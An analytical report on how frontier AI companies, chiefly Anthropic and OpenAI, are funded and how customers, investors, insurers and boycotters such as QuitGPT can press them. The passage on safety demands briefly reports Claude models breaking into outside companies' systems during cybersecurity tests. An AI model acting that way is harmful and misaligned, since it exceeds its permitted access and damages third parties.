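# Where frontier AI companies get their money, and which payers can change what they do

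## The main sources of money, and how a payer can press a company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else, while Google, Meta and SpaceX train such models inside much larger businesses. Training the models and running them for users both take a great deal of computing, which the companies pay for with money from customers, investors and lenders. Sometimes one of these payers tries to use its position to change what a company does, such as whom it sells to, which uses it forbids or who controls it. A payer's leverage is its ability to make a company do something it would not otherwise do. That leverage depends on the kind of money the payer supplies and how easily the company could get the same money elsewhere.

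### Revenue and capital

Revenue is money that customers pay for products. Capital is money that investors or lenders provide in exchange for shares or a promise of repayment. When a customer leaves, the company loses future revenue. An investor who has already paid for shares cannot take the money back, and selling the shares to somebody else doesn't change how much cash the company has. But an unhappy investor can stay out of the next round of fundraising. If enough investors do that, the company's cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will fund it, goes up. Lenders have somewhat more power over the company than shareholders do, because loans fall due and usually carry terms that the borrower must keep.

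The main streams are these:

- **Business usage fees:** companies and software developers pay by the amount of text or code that a model reads and writes for them.
- **Subscriptions:** individuals and firms pay a fixed monthly price per person.
- **Advertising:** advertisers pay to reach people who use a free chatbot, or the other products of a company that owns one.
- **Government contracts:** ministries, agencies and armed forces buy models, often on special terms.
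- **Cloud companies:** Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing from their own data centres. They also resell AI models to their customers and buy shares in the companies that make them.
- **Sovereign funds:** these are investment funds that states own.
- **Public shareholders:** anyone can buy shares once a company lists on a stock exchange.
- **Lenders:** banks and bondholders lend, and so do buyers of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares.

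Anthropic, for example, earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company. It had raised $141 billion from investors, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for its share sale. It had spent very little of that money. Its day-to-day operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months, so it could pay its current bills without new investors.

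A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing for years ahead, often with minimum payments regardless of use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion by November 2026, nearly all of them for computing, with about half of the total due before the end of 2030. Unless revenue grows very fast, investors and lenders will have to cover part of the cost.

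Some money is hard to classify. Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing, so part of what they invest comes back to them as cloud spending. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that this makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud demand would exist without the investment. Similarly, the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, which supply Anthropic's computing systems, joined Google and Microsoft in agreeing to put a combined $26 billion into its November share sale, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

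### Stand-alone companies and divisions of larger groups

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they depend on what customers pay and what outsiders invest. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing that it expects in 2027.

Google and Meta can pay for their AI work from their parent companies' profits, which come mostly from advertising. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, can draw on income from rockets and satellite internet, but it also turned to outside investors, raising $85.7 billion in a share sale in June 2026.

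Among the leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for their models with money from other businesses, such as online shopping, games and video. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek and paid for its early work. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has no such parent and relies on customers and outside investors, including Alibaba.

Cancelled subscriptions would therefore hurt OpenAI more than Google, because ChatGPT subscriptions are part of the income that keeps OpenAI going, while subscriptions to Gemini, Google's model, cover only a small part of Gemini's funding. But payers can also press a large company through its other businesses. For example, an advertiser who objects to Google's conduct in AI could withhold money from its search business, where Google makes its profits.

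### How headline revenue figures mislead

A payer's weight is its share of the company's total money, but that total is hard to measure. AI companies usually publicise a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Because the business is growing so fast, the run rate can be more than double the company's revenue over the past twelve months.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, July to September, was $16.956 billion. Four such quarters would make $67.8 billion. Yet in a filing on 10 November Anthropic gave its run rate at the end of October as about $81 billion, close to the $80 billion that Sacra had estimated. The higher number comes from a shorter and later window. As Ehsan explains, Anthropic takes usage fees from the latest 28 days and multiplies them by 13, which makes 364 days, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. (Karen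 Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had described the same method in May, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.)

Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months through September 2026 was about $35.3 billion, and neither number above is a full year's revenue. The total combines $33.242 billion from the first nine months of 2026 with about $2 billion from the last quarter of 2025. The last-quarter figure is 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion minus the $2.545 billion that came in the first nine months of that year.

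| Anthropic's yearly revenue, stated as | Months behind the figure | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue earned over the past year | October 2025 to September 2026 | $35.3 billion |
| Third quarter times four | July to September 2026 | $67.8 billion |
| Run rate at 31 October | October 2026 | $81 billion |

The figures are consistent. Sacra puts the run rate at $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September. Revenue for the quarter between them came in at an annual rate of around $68 billion, midway between the two. The run rate then rose another $10 billion in October, to about $81 billion. But the choice of figure changes how important a payer looks. A customer who spends $1 billion a year accounts for nearly 3% of the $35.3 billion but little more than 1% of the $81 billion. A fair comparison uses the payer's spending and the company's revenue over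 the same months. A run rate is also not a forecast, and Anthropic warned investors that its growth would slow, possibly sharply, and that holidays can affect the number.

In September 2026 several news outlets reported OpenAI's run rate as $70 billion, but in October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, though OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of business. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the gap to sales that OpenAI makes through partners such as cloud companies. Reuters also cited a source for the lower figure, "almost $50 billion" for September, in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, published by KSL.

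Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 (an invented figure). Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, would record $80 in revenue and no expense. Both would keep $80, and both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, says the choice depends on how each company sees its part in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

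Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are about $71 billion and $70 billion when partner sales are counted in full and September figures are used for both. This comparison is rough, since the two figures may not cover the same weeks, but it is more accurate than comparing Anthropic's $81 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion, which makes Anthropic look more than 50% larger.

Anthropic depends less on its next investor than its third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of the loss to an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, and as the company became more valuable, so did the shares that noteholders could claim. Accounting rules record that increase as a loss, although no cash goes out. The loss from running the business was $567 million, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion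 available in cash, short-term investments and unused credit.

### Exit, voice and conditional funding

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what dissatisfied customers and members do. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. An AI company's payers can exit if they stop buying from it, lending to it or holding its shares, and they can use voice through votes, board seats, talks or complaints.

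A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could go elsewhere. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. And exit puts pressure on a company only if the loss affects the people who run it. Hirschman had seen this with the Nigerian railways. Dissatisfied shippers moved their goods to lorries, but the trains did not get better. The railway had lost its most demanding customers, and the state covered the missing income, so its managers had little reason to mind.

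An investor's say in a company depends on the rights that come with its money, and even a large investor may have no formal say. Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, the 10 November 2026 version of its prospectus, describes a class of shares, Class N, that has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes except where the law requires them. The holders are mainly "strategic business partners", who can still press Anthropic informally, and it has good reasons to listen.

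Conditional funding is money that a payer provides, or leaves in place, only if the company meets a stated condition. An investor might promise a sum in two parts and release the second only after the company changes its legal structure. A customer might insist that the purchase contract forbid or permit a certain use. Conditional funding is clearer than a threat to leave because both sides know the demand and the sum at stake beforehand, and the company does not have to guess whether the payer is serious. However, an outsider must be able to check whether the company has met the condition, and the payer has less leverage after paying the last instalment.

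### When a threat works

To compare cases one needs some rule for when a threat to withdraw money should succeed. The one used here is a home-made simplification and not an established result. A company gives way when:

**chance that the payer carries out the threat × (money lost − money replaced) > cost of complying**

Suppose a customer pays $10 billion a year and threatens to leave unless the company withdraws a product. The company thinks there is an even chance that the customer means it, and expects to replace $4 billion of the lost annual revenue by selling to others. The expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × (10 − 4), or $3 billion a year. If withdrawing the product would cost $2 billion a year, the company should withdraw it.

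Now suppose that refusing in public would win new customers worth $2 billion a year, whether or not the old one leaves. That gain cuts the expected loss from $3 billion to $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost of complying. The company should then refuse, even though the threat is as large and as credible as before.

The money replaced may be the hardest term to judge. It should include costs the company no longer has to pay. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was renting computing at short notice. It said this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts, and blamed its operating loss mainly on this. If a big customer had left in those months, Anthropic would have lost revenue, but it could probably also have rented less of its most expensive computing, so the damage would have been smaller than the customer's bill.

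An AI company can sometimes replace an investor almost completely. Ehsan mentions reports that investors had ordered far more Anthropic shares than were on offer. If one of them had dropped out, Anthropic would have had to accept a slightly lower share price at most. Losing the same investor would matter much more in a bad market, and investors' mood can change quickly. The Milwaukee Sun noted that even as Anthropic was setting its share price, investors worried that rising interest rates would prevent several data-centre developers from borrowing.

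How likely a payer is to carry out a threat depends largely on how much doing so would hurt the payer. A firm that has built its products around one model would need months of work to switch to another. A cloud company that owns shares in an AI company lowers the value of those shares if it cuts that company off. AI companies may therefore not fear such threats, even when they involve large sums.

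Complying can also harm a company in non-financial ways. Staff may resign over a concession, and a company that yields once can expect other payers to press it too. Some managers will accept a loss rather than do what they think is wrong. The rule does not cover persuasion, or payers with enough votes to decide the matter themselves. It applies equally to customers who demand weaker safeguards and those who demand stronger ones. It is mainly useful for checking explanations of a company's behavior. If a company gave way when it stood to lose very little by refusing, or held out when it stood to lose a great deal, the money probably does not explain what it did.

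## Anthropic's business customers

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and many of them can leave at short notice. The most detailed public figures on these customers are in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which extended the accounts to the end of September.

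### Who pays

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra. In the third quarter of 2025 it was only $1.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Usage fees made up $26.3 billion (79%) of the nine-month total, and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%). Firms buy subscriptions too, so these figures don't separate businesses from individuals. A seat on Anthropic's plan for teams costs between $20 and $125 a month. The plan for large organisations charges for both seats and usage, so a single company's bill can add to both totals.

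Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to 30 September. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers paid the other $9.2 billion. That averages roughly $230 each, close to the price of a year's basic individual subscription. Rijo counts more than 1,900 customers above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million.

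Existing customers have also increased their spending very quickly. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that these customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had spent a year earlier. Growth this fast can hide discontent. If an unhappy firm increased its spending eightfold instead of the tenfold it had planned, Anthropic's accounts would still show rapid growth.

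### How much depends on the largest customers

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. No customer supplied more than 10%, so the largest paid at most about $3.3 billion.

The top five customers' share was falling, however. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. (The share from usage fees is also 79%, apparently by coincidence.) If the same five firms led throughout the year, their share in the first half must have been about 29%.

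| 2026 | January to June | July to September | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Share from the five largest customers | about 29% | 21% | about 25% |
| Amount from the five largest customers | $4.7 billion | $3.6 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Average for each of the five | $0.9 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

The first column covers two quarters, so the big customers were spending about 50% more per quarter by the summer, but everyone else's spending grew faster.

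Anthropic's five largest customers paid an average of about $0.7 billion each in the third quarter, or 4% each of that quarter's revenue. Revenue had grown by $5.4 billion since the second quarter, more than all five paid together, so losing one of them would have slowed Anthropic's growth without stopping it. The loss could still have alarmed investors in the weeks before a share sale, but I know of no large customer that tried to exploit this.

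Press accounts of the filings do not name the five. The best clues are from 2025, when two customers each supplied 12% of revenue, or about $550 million, according to a Reuters report summarised by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). The news site The Information had reported earlier that two customers were together paying about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's run rate was about $4 billion. Some investors guessed that these were Cursor, maker of a popular AI coding program, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The guess is plausible because both products rely on Claude, but neither Anthropic nor the two firms have confirmed it in these accounts.

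It also matters whether a reseller counts as a customer. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 50% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That is about $8 billion. If each marketplace counted as one customer, their first-half sales alone would make up nearly all of the top five customers' $8.3 billion, leaving almost no room for their summer sales. Anthropic is therefore almost certainly counting the firms that buy through the marketplaces as its customers, at least for most of these sales.

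The cloud companies may still be among the five as users. All three buy Claude for their own use or for their products, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A firm like Cursor, which builds Claude into a product it sells, is a customer in the ordinary sense, even though its own users create the demand.

### Easy to leave, harder to replace

Customers can often reduce their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) explain in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A customer that pays by usage can reduce its Anthropic bill the same day, without canceling, by sending its next request to another company's model.

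At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue. That equals about eleven weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the contracts may run for years. Contracted revenue had grown by 28% since June, more slowly than quarterly revenue, which had grown by 47%. Anthropic had also committed to pay $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, mostly for computing.

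Anthropic is trying to change this by offering usage discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they cannot cancel. These customers give up much of their leverage because, even if they complain, Anthropic knows it will still receive most of the money for the length of the contract.

Products that offer several models make it even easier to leave Anthropic. Cursor and GitHub Copilot let their users choose between Claude and its rivals. Sacra describes companies that pay both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Cursor has also built its own model, Composer 2.5, on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. Meta and Microsoft also wanted to rely less on outside AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, October 2026).

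Other customers stay mostly because of the work they have already put in. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note published before the prospectus, cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Firms have built it into their automated systems for testing and releasing software, and into their procedures for complying with regulations. To replace it, they would have to rewrite instructions, test the new model on their own code and go through approval again. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that these switching costs last.

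The consulting firm PwC has a further reason to stay, because it builds Claude into projects it sells to clients. Changing suppliers would affect the clients' systems as well as PwC's own.

These ties make a customer unlikely to leave suddenly and completely, but they do little to stop it from sending new projects elsewhere. This is easy for the customer to do, and Anthropic cannot tell from a fall in usage alone whether the customer disliked the price, the model or the company's conduct.

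### What buyers have pressed for

Price is the best-documented complaint. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies realizing in June how much they were spending on Claude. It cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% of respondents said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. About half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried notes that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter.

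Anthropic lowered its prices. It estimated that the cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue. OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively at the time, so buyers had a cheaper option and no single customer had to threaten Anthropic to get lower prices. Many buyers comparing prices had more effect than one large buyer could have expected from making a demand.

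Customers also want to use what they pay for. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that new usage limits frustrated many of them. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. Some of that may have gone to research, but the spending suggests that Anthropic would pay a lot to avoid running short of capacity.

It is harder to tell how much business Anthropic lost over its data retention rules, which set how long it keeps what customers send. Mowshowitz lists retention problems with Fable, Anthropic's model for long and demanding projects, among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. But he also mentions that users disliked several versions of Opus, another Claude model, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some American firms compete on retention by running Kimi K3 for customers and promising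 to keep no data at all.

A bank or a law firm may have good reasons to insist that a supplier retain less data, but this can conflict with safety. A supplier that deletes conversations immediately cannot search them later for misuse.

Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. This is a clear case of a customer moving its spending because of something Anthropic did, but it doesn't seem to have changed Anthropic's plans. Sacra still lists legal work among the fields Anthropic is expanding into.

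Sacra does not say how much Spellbook spent, but even a customer paying Anthropic $10 million would have supplied only 0.03% of its nine-month revenue. Giving up the legal market to keep one such customer would make no commercial sense. Moving to OpenAI also gives Spellbook limited protection, since OpenAI sells its own products for office work and could become a competitor too.

### Have customers demanded safety?

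In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A worried customer could have used its contract to require prompt notice of such incidents, safety test results, or the right to send in its own inspectors. It could also have made further spending depend on these terms, which would have been conditional funding.

Neither Sacra nor Fried mentions a customer that did so, or one that left because of the incidents. This is weak evidence, because both were writing about Anthropic's finances and purchase contracts are usually private, so a large bank could have won strict terms without either of them hearing of it. Third-quarter revenue rose by 47% even though the disclosures began in July, which rules out a mass departure. Some buyers may still have held back, and growth did slow from 144% the quarter before.

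The closest thing to a documented demand concerns Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. But those customers would be worried about whether they could keep using Claude rather than about whether it is safe.

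Business customers have reason to press harder on price than on safety, because they pay their own bills, but when a model breaks into somebody else's system, the harm falls on an outsider. They have more reason to care about safety when an agent has access to their own files and networks, which the same behaviour could damage. They will therefore probably ask for controls on what Claude can do inside their systems before they ask how Anthropic tests its next model.

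### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least as much as each of its five largest customers paid on average.

These customers can't pressure Anthropic by threatening to leave, since making themselves known would probably get them cut off. But Anthropic loses their money whenever it enforces its rules against them, so it has a financial reason to enforce the rules less strictly. If it had lost all their money without saving anything on costs, its operating loss for the nine months would have more than doubled from $1.3 billion.

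Enforcement would have cost Anthropic less than the lost revenue, because it would no longer have had to serve the customers it removed. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving customers in the first half at $2.4 billion, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, removing every rule-breaker would have cost Anthropic between $1.4 billion and $2.0 billion after savings. The savings would have been larger if it had dropped its most expensive short-term computing first, or sold the freed capacity to customers who had run into usage limits.

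Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this money comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation, because it helps competitors catch up. It has less to gain commercially from removing a customer whose use is dangerous to others but harmless to Anthropic. The published range does not separate revenue from these two kinds of use, so readers cannot tell from it how much revenue Anthropic would give up for safety alone.

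### Insurers

Insurers can also impose conditions. An insurer might refuse to cover a factory without sprinklers, or charge more to cover it. An AI developer's insurer could similarly ask for safety tests or limits on what a model may do unsupervised, which would give the developer a reason to comply before anything went wrong.

This works only if the insurer offers cover that the company wants. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. This warning is about insurers' capacity to pay and does not establish that they are refusing to insure AI companies. They may well cover smaller losses, such as an ordinary data breach, under conditions they set.

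Sacra also notes that liabilities could exceed Anthropic's cover, but neither it nor Nolan describes any safety condition that an insurer has set. It is hard to see how an insurer could set one for the worst losses, because where no policy is on sale, the insurer has nothing to withhold and Anthropic pays no premium that would rise as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic's shareholders would bear the loss up to the value of the company, and the people harmed, or their governments, would bear the rest.

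## OpenAI's subscribers and the QuitGPT boycott

OpenAI gets a much larger share of its revenue from individuals than Anthropic does, so it has more to lose if they leave. In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using ChatGPT, at first because of an executive's political donations and later also because of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI changed that agreement within three days of announcing it, too soon for lost subscriptions to have cost it much.

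### What OpenAI earns, and from whom

OpenAI is private and publishes only selected figures, and journalists get the others from unnamed sources. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method similar to Anthropic's.

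Actual revenue has been lower. *OpenAI*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second. Landymore puts third-quarter revenue 50% above the second quarter's, which would make it about $10 billion.

Businesses supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra. They pay per seat for ChatGPT and by usage for the coding agent Codex and direct access to the models. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, so their share of revenue has probably grown since the summer.

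Most of the rest comes from consumer subscriptions. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, the latest count available. The standard plan, Plus, costs $20 a month, and a cheaper one called Go costs $8 in the United States. Fifty million people on Plus would pay $12 billion a year, and the same number on Go would pay $4.8 billion. The total was probably between these figures, unless a great many subscribers had Pro plans, which cost $100 a month or more.

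OpenAI's advertising business is new and still small. It reached an annual run rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's reported target for 2026 was $2.5 billion. If sales rose steadily from zero, the company had taken in about $0.3 billion by the end of August. In that case, it would have needed about $550 million a month for the rest of the year to reach the target, more than six times the August rate.

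| OpenAI figure | Amount | Date | Whose figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run rate | about $50 billion | end of November 2026 | press report, unnamed sources |
| Quarterly revenue | $6.7 billion | April to June 2026 | research firm |
| Businesses' share of revenue | more than 50% | 2026 | research firm |
| Growth in business run rate | doubled | July to September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Consumer subscribers | more than 50 million | February 2026 | research firm |
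| Weekly ChatGPT users | 1.2 billion | 2 November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Advertising run rate | $1 billion | 31 August 2026 | OpenAI |

### The campaign and its counts

QuitGPT began in response to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2025, Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), an article on the public-relations trade site Everything-PR, reports that they were the largest donors in MAGA Inc.'s year-end report by about $5 million. They gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation of AI. The campaign also objected that ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, was using a tool built on GPT-4 to screen job applications.

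In February, QuitGPT promised on its website to stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, Republicans and their "Big Tech SuperPAC". OpenAI answered that its employees donate as private individuals and that the company had given nothing to super PACs. Subscribers pay OpenAI, but the donations came from the Brockmans' own money, so a boycott could affect them only indirectly, for example by making colleagues or investors uneasy enough to object. Everything-PR's account from June mentions a defence of the donations but no promise by Brockman to stop.

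The campaign grew quickly after 27 February, when OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had collapsed over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. QuitGPT's organisers then widened their demands. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, they asked OpenAI to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They still wanted the donations to stop. They said the boycott would continue until OpenAI had met the demands and somebody had verified it.

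The published totals range from 17,000 to 4.5 million, largely because they count different things.

| When | Number claimed | What the people counted had done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February, early count | 17,000 | signed a pledge that they had cancelled or would cancel |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | shared the campaign on social media or joined on its website |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | cancelled, shared or signed up |
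| About a week after the agreement | 2.5 million | cancelled, pledged to stop or shared |
| Later interview, undated | 4.5 million | joined through social media or the petition |
| 17 June | 700,000 | "pledged to cancel" |

The smallest figure, from TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, is the only one limited to people who signed a statement about cancelling. Futurism was already reporting 700,000 supporters in mid-February, and the campaign's count included people who had only shared a post, according to a footnote on its site. The March totals come from Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and both count sharing as well as cancelling.

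The June figure is therefore not a fall from 4.5 million. Everything-PR seems to have repeated the February number and said all those people had pledged to cancel, which the campaign had not claimed. Even a signed pledge is weak evidence of lost revenue, because the signer may never have paid for ChatGPT, may not follow through, or may resubscribe a month later.

The organisers told Psst.org that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations, or about 0.4% of the 50 million subscribers. That is far lower than any of their recent totals. Psst.org had not verified the number, and I have found no other estimate. Its introduction to the interview nevertheless credits the campaign with mobilising over four million people to cancel.

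### What users did

OpenAI has not published cancellation data, so the best independent evidence comes from Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage. In the days after the agreement, Claude passed ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time, according to Sensor Tower data reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

People also removed ChatGPT from their phones more often. Removals were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower figures carried by Techyes, and 132% higher in April. These percentages overstate the change in behaviour because ChatGPT also had more users, with 78% more monthly users in April 2026 than in April 2025. Removals per user in April were therefore about 30% higher than a year earlier (2.32 ÷ 1.78 = 1.30).

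Making the same correction for March requires a guess, because the figures include user growth only for January (168%) and April (78%). If growth in March was between the two, removals per user were about two to three times the level of a year earlier. So the reaction was large, but most of it had faded by the end of April. The organisers claimed, without giving a source, that removals rose "almost 600%" right after the agreement. That could also be true if it refers to the first few days.

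Removing the ChatGPT app doesn't cancel a subscription, and most ChatGPT users don't have one. People can also download Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Even before the agreement, one in five AI users had more than one AI app, according to data from the research firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026).

ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% on 31 May, according to Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. But the decline began before the boycott could have caused much of it, since Fortune was already describing ChatGPT's losses to Google's Gemini in early February. ChatGPT's weekly users kept increasing, from more than 900 million in early March to 1.2 billion in November.

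### The most the boycott could have cost

If all 700,000 people in the February count were paying $20 a month and cancelled for good, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year (700,000 × $20 × 12). That is about 0.7% of its revenue, which was $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, a rate of nearly $25 billion a year.

The likely loss was smaller. The organisers estimated 200,000 cancellations, which at $20 a month comes to $48 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue. A second estimate uses the 4.5 million people who joined the boycott. About one in eighteen ChatGPT users paid (50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users). If those who joined were as likely to pay as other users, about 250,000 of them were subscribers, and OpenAI would lose $60 million a year if they all cancelled.

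The loss would have exceeded $1 billion, or about 4% of revenue, only if all 4.5 million had been paying subscribers. OpenAI would also have saved on computing for the people who left. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at 33%. At that margin, losing $168 million in sales would reduce gross profit by about $55 million.

The organisers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The organisers seem to have multiplied the lost subscription revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its revenue, which was a little over 30. Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the end of March, a month after the boycott took off.

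The historian Rutger Bregman made the best case for the boycott in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He argues that people will cancel because it takes ten seconds and the alternatives are as good or better. He also argues that OpenAI needs revenue badly, and that its investors watch subscriber numbers closely enough that "every cancellation registers". On this view, a small loss of revenue could lead to a larger loss of capital.

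That mechanism is plausible for a company that depends on outside money. But investors would have to distinguish the boycott's effect from everything else that changes subscriber numbers, and 200,000 out of 50 million is only 0.4%. Subscribers who leave ChatGPT can also return just as easily.

Customers who found the product disappointing had a much bigger effect. If a run rate of $50 billion is 20% below expectations, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. The $12.5 billion gap is more than seventy times the $168 million ceiling. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the shortfall at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending.

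Institutions could reduce OpenAI's revenue faster than individuals can. The organisers said a supporter at the University of Edinburgh had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. Losing that contract would cost OpenAI as much as losing over 4,000 Plus subscribers.

### What OpenAI changed in the Pentagon agreement

OpenAI published part of the original contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

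Critics quickly noticed a gap in the surveillance clause. American agencies can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of individuals. It was unclear whether data on open sale counted as "private information". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, nearly conceded the point in a public question session that weekend. "We can’t protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," she wrote, though she added that the contract did prohibit mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

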